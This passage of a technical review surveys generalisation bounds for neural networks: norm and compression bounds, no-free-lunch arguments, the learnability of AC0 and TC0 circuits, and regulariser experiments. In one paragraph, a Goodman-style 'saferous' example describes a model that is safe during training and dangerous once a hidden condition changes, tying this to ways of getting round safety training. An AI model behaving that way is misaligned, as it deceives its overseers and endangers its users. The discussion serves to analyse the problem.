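With $B=10$, $R=1$ and a million examples, the bound is 0.02, however many weights there are. It still holds for real-valued weights because the loss is smooth, so small changes to the weights barely affect it and their later digits can be ignored.

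Peter Bartlett argued for this approach in 1996, claiming that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) extended the idea to deep networks, with bounds that can depend on the norms of the layers instead of their widths.

Ebtekar and colleagues explain that such bounds do not prove that functions with small weights are easier to learn. The same calculation works for all weights within a distance $B$ of any point $w_0$ fixed beforehand, so a learner whose weights decay towards an arbitrary list of numbers gets the same guarantee as one whose weights decay towards zero. The better centre is the one that lets the learner fit the data without moving far from it.

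### Do norms predict the test error of real networks?

Norm-based guarantees are usually too weak to be informative for deep networks. Many bounds contain a product of the layers' norms, which grows quickly with depth. For ten layers with a norm of 5 each, the product is nearly 10 million. Dividing it by the square root of the number of examples, say 50,000, still leaves about 44,000. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

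A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this on 2,187 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used three settings for each of seven choices, including depth, batch size and the strength of weight decay, and trained every network to about the same training loss. They checked whether networks with larger values of a measure also had larger gaps between training and test accuracy.

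They report rank correlations, which convert into the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order. Guessing scores 50%:

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs that differ only in weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the weights | 54% | 56% |
| Path norm | 69% | 67% |
| Distance from the initial weights | 37% | 17% |
| Bound from the layers' largest singular values | 23% | 46% |
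| Best sharpness measure | 74% | 87% |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can change the L2 norm but not the path norm. The sharpness measure in the last row shows how much the weights can be perturbed, relative to their size, before the training error rises.

In the weight decay column, the usual expectation that stronger decay means a smaller gap ranks 87% of the pairs correctly, as good as the best sharpness measure. The L2 norm ranks only 56% correctly. So weight decay did narrow the gap in most of these comparisons, but the weight norm was a poor predictor of which network had the smaller gap. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay works by making the norm small.

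Distance from the initial weights did even worse than chance. Jiang and colleagues found the same negative correlation among networks trained without weight decay, so the result does not seem to come from weight decay pulling weights away from where they started.

Even the better measures aren't reliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports a stricter test of 24 measures, based on their worst-case performance instead of their average. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

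Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, made small changes to the training of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing. With SGD and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to about 0.1, and it no longer consistently rose or fell as the training set grew. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised the path norm back above 100,000, but the test error barely changed across the three setups.

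They also prove that, in networks whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, any run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay has an equivalent run with an exponentially growing learning rate and varying weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights in the second can become arbitrarily large. Even the representation cost is no help in such a network, because one can shrink the real-valued weights of the normalised layers towards zero without changing the function.

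### A limit on this kind of explanation

Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, the condition that training error is close to test error for every function in a class. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning. They gave examples, including one with a linear classifier, where a learner does well but no useful bound of this type exists.

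Ebtekar and colleagues point out a gap in the argument, which depends on functions that do much worse on some training set than on new data. A guarantee on test error only needs to exclude the opposite case, where a function does well in training but badly on new data. But they also complete a proof that even this one-sided form of uniform convergence fails in a certain linear regression problem where learning succeeds. They conclude that it is still unclear whether explanations of this type apply to practical networks. Learning can work without uniform convergence, so a weak norm bound isn't evidence that a network will predict badly.

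### Bounds from compressing a trained network

One can also compress a trained network and apply an Occam-type bound to the compressed version. This avoids weight norms and uses whatever regularity the compression method can find. The compression has to be drastic. Uncompressed, a language model with 800 million 16-bit weights takes up 12.8 billion bits, so even with no training errors, the plain Occam bound would require almost 9 billion independent examples to guarantee a test error below 100%.

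*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, covering models with up to just over 800 million parameters. The method describes only the difference between the trained weights and their random starting values, and it combines two ways of restricting that difference to a small number of adjustable directions. Larger models had better bounds because they compressed the data more.

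Those bounds treat each document as one example, which keeps $m$ fairly small. The compressed models also write ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts every token, the word or word fragment that a model predicts at each step, so a document of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 data points. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the simple proof no longer applies, but the extra data points are enough to give non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

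These guarantees are valid, and they show that much of what a large model stores is unnecessary for predicting reasonably well. It is less clear whether they explain the original model's performance. Zhang and Louis found that, in the tightest such bounds for image classifiers, the compressed networks made many mistakes on the training data. As the training set grew, this training error rose towards the test error, while the bound's complexity term barely changed. The bounds were tight mainly because they were computed for poor networks whose training error was already close to their test error. Zhang and Louis didn't run this analysis on language models.

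Zhang and Louis get better results with a bound based on volume. It replaces code length with $\log_2(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set. The bound ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty and rose steadily as they corrupted more labels. However, they estimate $P$ from a theory of infinitely wide networks, and the bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit. It ignores the optimiser by design, so it can't show what weight decay adds.

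### Why should short descriptions fit the world?

These guarantees apply only after a learner has found a fit that is simple by its measure. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no method can be sure of finding one for every task. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit, and for any unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each label. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore gives every label of an unseen input a probability of $1/k$, however much data it has seen, as in the modulo-19 example.

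Testing hypotheses on held-out data doesn't help such a learner. If it picks a random function that fits the training set and checks it on 20 new binary labels, the function has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. A function that passes is still right only half the time on the remaining unseen inputs, because the check selects only for agreement on those 20.

The theorem is consistent with the Occam bound because, for nearly all functions, no short hypothesis fits a large training set, so the bound has no hypothesis to apply to. Together, the two results show that a learner can avoid overfitting by considering only hypotheses with short descriptions, but it may then fail to fit the training data.

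Ebtekar and colleagues argue that justifying a preference for simple functions by their past success only moves the problem from single tasks to the sequence of tasks. If we number all the possible functions, we can treat the sequence of tasks a learner meets as one large function that maps "task 1", "task 2" and so on to these numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to this function too. After any number of solved tasks, every possible next task is compatible with the record, and equally many continuations of the record begin with each one.

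Evolution illustrates this. In a vast hypothetical population, every creature computes some function and survives each day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the survivors have perfect records after three days but do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if the starting population already contained more of the right kind. In real biology it plausibly did, since molecules form simple computing machinery more easily than complicated machinery.

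Counting all functions equally is itself a prior, and one that nobody holds. Anyone who objects to the argument on these grounds still accepts its main point, that the data don't supply the prior. If we already trust induction, the success of neural networks on images and text is good evidence that their preferences among functions suit such tasks, but it can't justify trusting induction in the first place.

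### Simple in which language?

A preference for short programs also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every program length by at most a constant. If translating between two languages takes 10,000 bits, then for an error of 1% the Occam bound requires up to 693,000 more examples with the worse language. That is a small addition to 20 million, but with only a few thousand examples, the choice of language could determine whether the bound guarantees anything.

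Philosophers including Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Tom Sterkenburg have challenged universal induction as an ideal for learning. Musat cites Herrmann and Neth for what he calls the theory's main limitation, that on finite data one can pick a language to match any notion of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Citing Sterkenburg, Ebtekar and colleagues raise a similar objection to this argument, asking what the complexity is relative to and why that is the right choice.

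They give an example from AI safety, adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Some condition $E$ holds throughout training and fails once people use the system. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data fit "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. "Be safe" is simpler in English, where defining "saferous" requires mentioning $E$, but in a language where "saferous" is a basic word and "safe" isn't, "be safe" is the rule that has to mention $E$. They suggest that most methods for getting around a language model's safety training introduce a condition like $E$.

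### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by proposing that a learner should favour accessible methods rather than absolutely simple ones. A method is accessible if a short program can produce it using the learner's information vantage point, meaning everything the learner already has, including its hardware, stored data, known languages and past experience. For example, the text of *Hamlet* takes many thousands of bits to write out, but a computer with an internet connection can produce it with a one-line download command. Similarly, a learner can specify a language it already knows with a short pointer, which removes much of the arbitrariness in choosing a language.

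Formally, they give Solomonoff's universal predictor access to a string $q$ that contains this information. Let $L$ be the total log loss on a sequence $x$, the number of bits by which the predictor failed to foresee it. For any rival predictor with code $p$, they prove that

$$L(\text{universal predictor with } q)-L(\text{rival})\;\le\; I^q(p:x)+c$$

Here $I^q(p:x)$ is the number of bits by which $p$ shortens the description of $x$ when $q is already known, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. Suppose a rival loses 0.30 bits per label on 10,000 labels, and its code contains 500 bits of information about the labels that isn't in $q$. Then the universal predictor loses at most 0.35 bits per label, ignoring $c$.

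The bound is tighter than the usual one, which grows with the rival's whole length. If a rival's code includes a million random digits unrelated to the data, those digits make it much longer but add almost nothing to $I^q(p:x)$.

A second theorem shows that nobody can create the missing information. A new program of $r$ bits, even one that uses coin flips, produces predictors that contain on average at most about $r$ bits of additional information about $x$. To beat the universal predictor by a wide margin, someone would have to know something about the answers that isn't in $q$. If physical processes are computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, this limit also applies to human engineers.

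This is a different kind of answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. It guarantees that no method the learner could realistically have used would have done much better than the universal predictor. It doesn't guarantee that the world is simple or that the predictions will be accurate.

The guarantee has two limits that matter for neural networks. First, it ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, someone in Plato's time might have discovered the transformer. Second, it covers log loss but not the number of wrong answers. Someone who could compute the universal predictor's guesses could build a sequence of labels that makes every guess wrong. On 10,000 such labels the predictor would make 10,000 mistakes, while the better of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would make at most 5,000. No program can generate this sequence in full, so it may never arise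 naturally, but it rules out a general theorem for error rates.

Their view also changes what a regulariser ought to penalise. For an untrained network, the vantage point contains little more than basic computing operations, so it is reasonable to measure the weights from zero. For a pretrained model, the vantage point also includes the pretrained weights. A function that can be reached by a small adjustment to those weights is then highly accessible, even if the resulting weights have a large norm. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights therefore fits this notion of accessibility better than decay towards zero.

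## Constant-depth circuits: how many examples and how much computing time

The guarantees on test error don't account for the time it takes to find a simple function that fits, and no practical method finds the shortest program or the smallest circuit. A learner could try to avoid this problem by considering only a restricted class of functions, and constant-depth circuits are an obvious candidate because a neural network also has a fixed number of layers. For one such class, learning takes much less computing time than brute force if the inputs are random bits. For a slightly larger class, which contains the functions that ordinary networks compute, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no fast learner exists.

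### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of efficient learning in 1984, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys the results that followed. The learner knows a class of functions, but not which member of the class is the target $f$. It receives random inputs with their correct labels, and has to output a hypothesis $h$ with

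$$\Pr[h(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon$$

A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every target in the class and every input distribution. It is efficient if the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in the number of input bits $n$ and in $1/\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose the target is an AND of some of 100 variables or their negations. The learner starts with all 200 literals and deletes every literal that is false in some input labelled 1. If there were four variables, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the input 1100 were labelled 1, the learner would delete NOT $a$, NOT $b$, $c$ and $d$. With 100 variables there are $3^{100}$ possible rules, so by the Occam bound about 11,400 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. A computer can process them in well under a second.

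By the same bound, polynomially many examples are enough even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Finding a circuit that fits them is hard, though nobody can prove this without further assumptions. Servedio points out that if P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, then a fast learner for polynomial-size circuits also exists.

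### Finding the simplest formula is harder than predicting

Finding an OR of three terms that fits a set of examples is at least as hard as colouring a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. That colouring problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for finding the formula would imply P = NP.

The examples have one variable for each node of the graph. Each node becomes an input with a 0 in its own position and 1s elsewhere, labelled 1. Each edge becomes an input with 0s in the positions of its two nodes and 1s elsewhere, labelled 0. If the graph has a valid colouring, three terms fit these examples, one for each colour. The term for red is the AND of the variables of all nodes that aren't red, and the other two terms follow the same rule. Any three terms that fit the examples also give a valid colouring.

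But a learner that only has to predict can avoid this problem. Multiplying out a three-term formula gives an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three literals. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million such clauses. The learner can treat each clause as a new variable and use the same elimination method as before. This is improper learning, in which the hypothesis may lie outside the target's class.

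Choosing a set of clauses, a less simple hypothesis than a three-term formula, saves computing time but requires more examples. For an error of 1%, the Occam bound requires about 33,000 examples to choose a three-term formula and about 92 million to choose a set of clauses.

For general circuits, the corresponding search is the minimum circuit size problem. The task is to decide, given a function's complete truth table and a number $s$, whether some circuit with at most $s$ gates computes the function. For a function of 20 bits, the table has about a million entries. Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, described it as a rare example of a problem in NP that nobody had either solved in polynomial time or proved NP-complete. A learner searching for the smallest circuit has to solve a version of this problem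 with most of the table missing.

### AC0, TC0 and one pass through a transformer

AC0 is the class of functions computable by circuits with a constant number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates, each with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Majority gates let circuits count, which allows them to add or multiply $n$ numbers in a constant number of layers.

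These are the main operations in a transformer, and one pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a TC0 circuit can carry it out if the numbers involved don't have too many bits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves this for numbers with on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. For an input of 65,536 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is 16 bits.

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to softmax attention with polynomially many bits. It also covers exact arithmetic for hard attention that averages over ties, provided that the weights are fractions and the network has no layer normalisation. If each number has only a constant number of bits, a transformer falls within the smaller class AC0, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). The same paper proves that constant-depth, polynomial-width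 transformers can compute every function in TC0. Learning whatever such a transformer can compute is therefore as hard as learning TC0.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer that writes on the order of $\log n$ symbols before answering still falls within TC0. There are only polynomially many chains of that length (two symbols and ten steps give 1,024), so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the transformer would have written.

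Chiang's example of a task beyond TC0 is deciding whether a logical formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true. This assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of functions that polynomial-size formulas can compute. Most researchers believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a task of the same difficulty, multiplying up to 128 elements of a group with 60 members. Small transformers that learned to write out the running product answered correctly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when what they had written was erased. Transformers trained without intermediate steps did well only on short inputs, and adding layers raised the length at which they failed.

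### The low-degree algorithm

The main positive result about learning constant-depth circuits is by Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan, who published it in full in 1993. They assume that the inputs are uniformly random bits and the target is in AC0.

The method writes the target as a polynomial. If inputs and outputs are −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, every Boolean function has exactly one expression of the form

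$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

where $S$ ranges over all subsets of the variables. The product is the parity of the bits in $S$, and the number of bits in $S$ is its degree. The numbers $\hat f(S)$ are the Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority of three bits is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so each square is a share of the function's total weight. Majority has three quarters of its weight on degree one and a quarter on degree three.

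Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that AC0 functions have nearly all their weight on low degrees. The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, so its output becomes constant, while a gate with few inputs usually depends on very few of the remaining bits. Johan Håstad's switching lemma makes this precise for an OR of small ANDs. After the random fixing, it can usually be rewritten as an AND of small ORs and merged with the next layer, so the circuit has one layer fewer. Repeating this leaves a function of only a few bits, which has no high-degree terms. If the original function had much weight on high degrees, some of it would usually have remained.

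*On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) states the resulting bound with its constants. For a circuit with $M$ gates and depth $d$,

$$\sum_{|S|>t}\hat f(S)^2\le 2M\cdot2^{-t^{1/d}/20}$$

The learner can predict $f$ without finding the circuit. Each coefficient is the average of $f(x)\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ over all inputs, so the learner can estimate every coefficient from the same random examples. It estimates those up to some degree $t$, adds up the corresponding terms to get a polynomial $g$, and predicts the sign of $g(x)$. If the sign is wrong, $g(x)$ and $f(x)$ differ by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of $(f(x)-g(x))^2$. This average equals the weight above degree $t$ plus the sum of the squared errors of the estimates.

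There are about $n^t$ coefficients to estimate, and $t$ has to grow like a power of $\log n$. The running time is therefore

$$n^{O\left((\log(n/\varepsilon))^d\right)}$$

which theorists call quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows, but only like a power of a logarithm. For large $n$ this is far less than the $2^n$ steps it takes to go through every input.

At realistic sizes the theorem guarantees very little. For a circuit with 10,000 gates and depth two, the bound on the weight above degree $t$ falls below 1% only at $t\approx175{,}000$. With 1,000 inputs, no term has a degree above 1,000, so the bound gives no information. Later work improved the constants, but even $n^{(\log_2 n)^2}$ steps is about $10^{298}$ for $n=1{,}000$, hardly better than $2^{1000}\approx10^{301}$. The improvement is much larger for a million inputs, where the same formula gives about $10^{2{,}400}$ steps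 instead of $10^{301{,}000}$.

The number of examples can be much smaller than the running time. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) proves that for circuits of size $s$,

$$\exp\Big(O(\log(s/\varepsilon))^{d-2}\cdot\log s\cdot\log(1/\varepsilon)\Big)\,\log(n/\delta)$$

examples are enough. For depth two and a fixed accuracy, this is polynomial in $s$ and only logarithmic in the number of inputs. Even in AC0, then, computing time is a tighter constraint than data.

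### Uniform inputs and large hypotheses

The low-degree algorithm relies heavily on the inputs being random. An AND of 50 literals is true for a random input with probability only $2^{-50}$, so the learner can ignore it. Under another distribution, the same AND might be true half the time. For an OR of polynomially many ANDs, the fastest known PAC learner that works for every distribution takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For circuits of depth three, Servedio reports that nobody has a method substantially faster than brute force.

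Unbalanced bits cause little trouble if they are independent, but correlated bits are harder. *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows weak correlations along the edges of a known graph. In the Ising model, one of the cases it covers, each pair of neighbouring bits that agree multiplies the probability of the input by a factor $\beta$. If each bit has at most four neighbours, the paper's quasi-polynomial learner works for $\beta$ between about 0.875 and 1.14. An earlier 2026 result by Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde, Moitra and Vasilyan allows $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2, but only on graphs such as grids, where the number of bits within a given distance grows slowly as the distance increases. Photographs and text probably have stronger dependencies than either result allows.

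The hypothesis is also far larger than a small circuit. With 100 inputs, a polynomial of degree ten can have 19 trillion terms. The algorithm predicts about as well as a small circuit but doesn't find one, so it is no substitute for a search for simple functions. It relies on the fact that AC0 functions have their Fourier weight on low degrees, which means that flipping a random bit of a random input rarely changes the output. This property is closer to smoothness than to having a short description.

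### Parity

Parity shows that a function can have a short description and still be sensitive to its input. A 1,000-bit list of which bits to include describes the parity of any subset of 1,000 input bits, but flipping any included bit changes the answer. All of parity's Fourier weight is on a single coefficient, whose degree is the number of included bits. AC0 functions have almost no weight at that degree when many bits are included, so constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits can barely beat guessing on such parities, a consequence that *On the Pauli Spectrum of QAC0* (2023) recounts. TC0 circuits can compute parity by counting the ones.

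Although the low-degree algorithm fails on large parities, there is a fast method for learning them. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in unknowns $s_i$, where $s_i=1$ if bit $i$ is included. The input 1011 with label 1, for instance, gives

$$s_1+s_3+s_4=1\pmod 2$$

With 1,000 unknowns, 1,010 random examples determine the solution with at least 99.9% probability, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about a billion elementary steps.

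This method depends on exact labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is below one in $10^{45}$. The fastest known algorithm for parity with this kind of noise takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Michael Kearns's statistical query model describes learners that tolerate noise. These learners ask for averages instead of seeing individual examples. For instance, a learner can ask for the average of the label times some function $g(x)$ with values −1 and 1, and it receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance $\tau$. If the target is a parity, this average is one of $g$'s Fourier coefficients. The squares of those coefficients add up to 1, so fewer than $1/\tau^2$ parities can give an average further than $\tau$ from zero. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others.

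With $\tau=0.001$, one query rules out at most a million of the $2^{1000}$ parities on 1,000 bits, so a learner would need about $10^{295}$ queries. This result requires no unproven assumption, unlike the hardness results based on cryptography.

Gradient descent also works with averages over examples, so it is more like a statistical-query learner than Gaussian elimination. The analogy isn't exact, since training on small batches uses information about individual examples, but it fits the failure of gradient descent on large parities. Even with the intermediate goals that help gradient descent on these parities, kernel methods, which predict labels from similarities between inputs, provably need exponential time or exponentially many examples, according to the discussion under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*.

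### Functions that hide a key

The strongest evidence that small circuits can be hard to learn comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom function family is a set of functions, each with its own secret key and each computable by a small circuit. Without the key, no fast algorithm can distinguish a function's labels from coin flips. A fast learner that predicted the labels better than guessing could be used to tell the two apart, so no such learner can exist.

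The obstacle is computing time rather than the number of examples. A 128-bit key picks out one of $2^{128}$ functions, and by the Occam bound about 9,300 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% for any key that fits them. But if the family is secure, nobody knows a way to find such a key that is much faster than trying them all.

Michael Kharitonov showed in 1993 that the low-degree algorithm is close to the best possible for AC0, even for a learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels. His result assumes that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as $77=7\times11$.

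Accounts of the exact assumption differ. Servedio describes it as factoring being hard even for some sub-exponential running time, whereas Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, say that factoring must not be possible in quasi-polynomial time. Servedio's version fits the usual form of the argument better. AC0 circuits can't do the necessary arithmetic on $n$-bit numbers, but they can on numbers with only $m=(\log n)^k$ bits. A learner that runs in time

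$$n^{(\log n)^c}=2^{(\log n)^{c+1}}=2^{m^{(c+1)/k}}$$

takes sub-exponential time in $m$, which is much longer than quasi-polynomial time. To rule out this learner, one has to assume that factoring is hard even with that much time.

A weaker assumption is enough to show that TC0 is hard to learn. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built pseudorandom functions that circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute. If no polynomial-time algorithm can factor Blum integers, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these circuits, even when inputs are uniformly distributed and the learner can also choose inputs to query. A learner can predict constant-depth circuits without majority gates in quasi-polynomial time, but nobody knows a way to do this once majority gates are added.

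A large quantum computer could factor these integers quickly, so neither result applies to quantum learners. A quantum learner given quantum examples, which combine all inputs in one quantum state, can learn polynomial-size ORs of ANDs in polynomial time, while the best known classical method with random examples takes quasi-polynomial time.

Arunachalam and colleagues show that this advantage probably doesn't extend to deeper circuits. They use the ring learning with errors problem (RLWE). In the basic version, learning with errors, the task is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations modulo $q$ whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. This is much like parity with noise. RLWE adds algebraic structure to the equations, which makes cryptography based on it more efficient.

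*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) replaces the random errors with rounding. Each input is a matrix of numbers modulo $q$. To compute the label, one multiplies the matrix by a secret list of $N$ numbers, combines the results with fixed integer weights, divides by $q$, rounds down, and adds up the outcomes modulo $q$. The labels contain no noise, and TC0 circuits can compute them. With unlimited time, a learner could identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to $N$.

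The security of Qian's construction relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast way to tell the labels from random ones would give fast quantum algorithms for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice (GapSVP) and for finding a full set of short independent vectors (SIVP), both to within a factor of roughly $q$. These algorithms would work on every lattice, so the labels are secure as long as the problems are hard on some lattices. The proof is long and new. Qian used a proof assistant to check one theorem in it, with code that AI wrote, but didn't verify that the formal proof follows the written one.

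| Functions | Learners that the result rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Classical, faster than some quasi-polynomial time | Factoring Blum integers is hard even in some sub-exponential time |
| TC0 | Classical, polynomial time | Factoring Blum integers takes more than polynomial time |
| AC0 | Quantum, time $n^{O((\log n)^\nu)}$ for some $\nu>0$ | For every $\eta>2$, RLWE of dimension $d$ takes more than $2^{O(d^{1/\eta})}$ quantum time |
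| TC0 | Quantum, polynomial time | RLWE takes more than polynomial quantum time |
| TC0 | Quantum, polynomial time, classical random examples only | GapSVP and SIVP are hard for quantum computers in the worst case |

All five results hold for uniform inputs and for learners that may output any kind of hypothesis. The first four also hold for learners that choose their own inputs.

The link between learning and cryptography also runs in the opposite direction. Oliveira and Santhanam prove that a typical circuit class either contains pseudorandom functions that withstand attacks by sub-exponential-size circuits or can be learned in sub-exponential time under the uniform distribution. The learner may choose which inputs to query and use a different program for each input length. In this setting, a class can be this hard to learn only if it contains such pseudorandom functions.

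### Bounding the weights instead of the depth

Networks with small weights are only some of the networks of a given depth, so the hardness results don't automatically apply to them. In 2016, Yuchen Zhang, Jason Lee and Michael Jordan studied networks in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most $L$. They proved that for a fixed depth, a fixed $L$ and activation functions similar to ReLU or the sigmoid, a polynomial-time kernel method can predict almost as well as the best such network, however many units that network has.

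This result is perhaps the best theoretical support for the idea that small weights make learning feasible. However, the learner is improper, meaning that it outputs a kernel predictor instead of finding the network with small weights. The result also does not cover gradient descent with weight decay.

The running time also depends on a factor that grows with the depth and with $L$, and $L$ is rarely small. In the zigzag network for the parity of $n$ bits, the absolute values of the output weights add up to about $2n$. In an ordinary network, if a unit has 1,000 incoming Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.025, their absolute values add up to about 20.

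Qian's result implies that this dependence can't be polynomial if the lattice assumption holds. Networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units can compute the labels in Qian's construction, using polynomially many units and weights of polynomial size, so $L$ is also polynomial in the number of inputs. A method that learned such networks in time polynomial in $L$ would learn the labels and break the assumption. Under that assumption, bounding the weights by a polynomial doesn't make even two hidden layers easy to learn, although the labels contain no noise and the learner may output any kind of predictor.

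The difficulty also arises with inputs that don't look like bits. As Qian recounts, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi showed in 2021 that shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs if local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a few input bits. For networks with two hidden layers, Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka later proved that statistical-query learners need more than polynomial resources on Gaussian inputs, even without noise in the labels.

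These results concern the hardest functions in each class, and ordinary images and text presumably don't depend on hidden cryptographic keys, so the results are compatible with the success of neural networks in practice. But they limit how one can explain that success. Constant depth reduces the computing time needed to predict AC0 functions of nearly independent bits, and a tight bound on the weights does the same for networks of a fixed depth, but the learner doesn't obtain the simplest function that fits the data in either case. For TC0 functions in general, a simple target and plenty of data aren't enough for fast learning, so an explanation of why training finds good functions also has to show what makes real tasks easier to learn than the hardest TC0 functions.

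## What training with weight decay selects in small experiments

The third premise of the argument for weight decay is that training finds the fit the penalty favours. Small artificial tasks are good for testing this because researchers already know the correct function and often a simple network that computes it. In the experiments on logical formulas, a weight penalty led to the shortest formula on some tasks, but the learner used random search over three possible values per weight. The evidence from more ordinary networks is mixed.

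### Starting from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues started training from networks that already solved the task. If the correct solution scores best under an objective, a network that starts there should stay there or move to an equally good solution.

The experiments used six tasks, each of which was to predict the next symbol in strings from an artificial language. Strings in the first language have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the second adds the same number of c's. The third consists of balanced parentheses. The fourth also has square brackets, so the network must track which kind to close next. The fifth contains nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and the sixth is a tiny fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

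The experiments used small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry information from each step to the next. For every task, Abudy and colleagues had a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones. They built two of these by hand and took three from earlier work. The sixth came from a search that already favoured short descriptions.

They compared L1, L2 and no penalty with minimising the total description length of the network and the data. They described each network by listing its units and connections and writing each weight as a fraction. The description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score better on the objective. To stop networks trained without a penalty from growing indefinitely, they capped the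 description at three times the golden network's length, so even the no-penalty baseline had some regularisation.

The test set contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its true probability. When the algorithm could change only the weights, the final test losses exceeded the best possible loss by these amounts:

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
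| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| English fragment | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

Every objective kept the network nearly correct on the first two languages, but only the description-length objective did so on the harder ones. An L2 penalty was clearly better than no penalty for nested sums and for two kinds of bracket, but not for English.

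In another experiment, the algorithm could also add and remove units and connections. The description-length runs ended between 0.4% below the optimum and 2.0% above it. A score below the optimum is possible because the test set leaves out long strings. The L1 runs ended 0.1% to 16.1% above the optimum, and the L2 runs 1.4% to 21.3% above it. On two of the six tasks, L2 did worse than no penalty.

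Gradient descent was possible on three tasks, because their golden networks use only differentiable activation functions. The optimiser was Adam. The table again gives the excess test loss:

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
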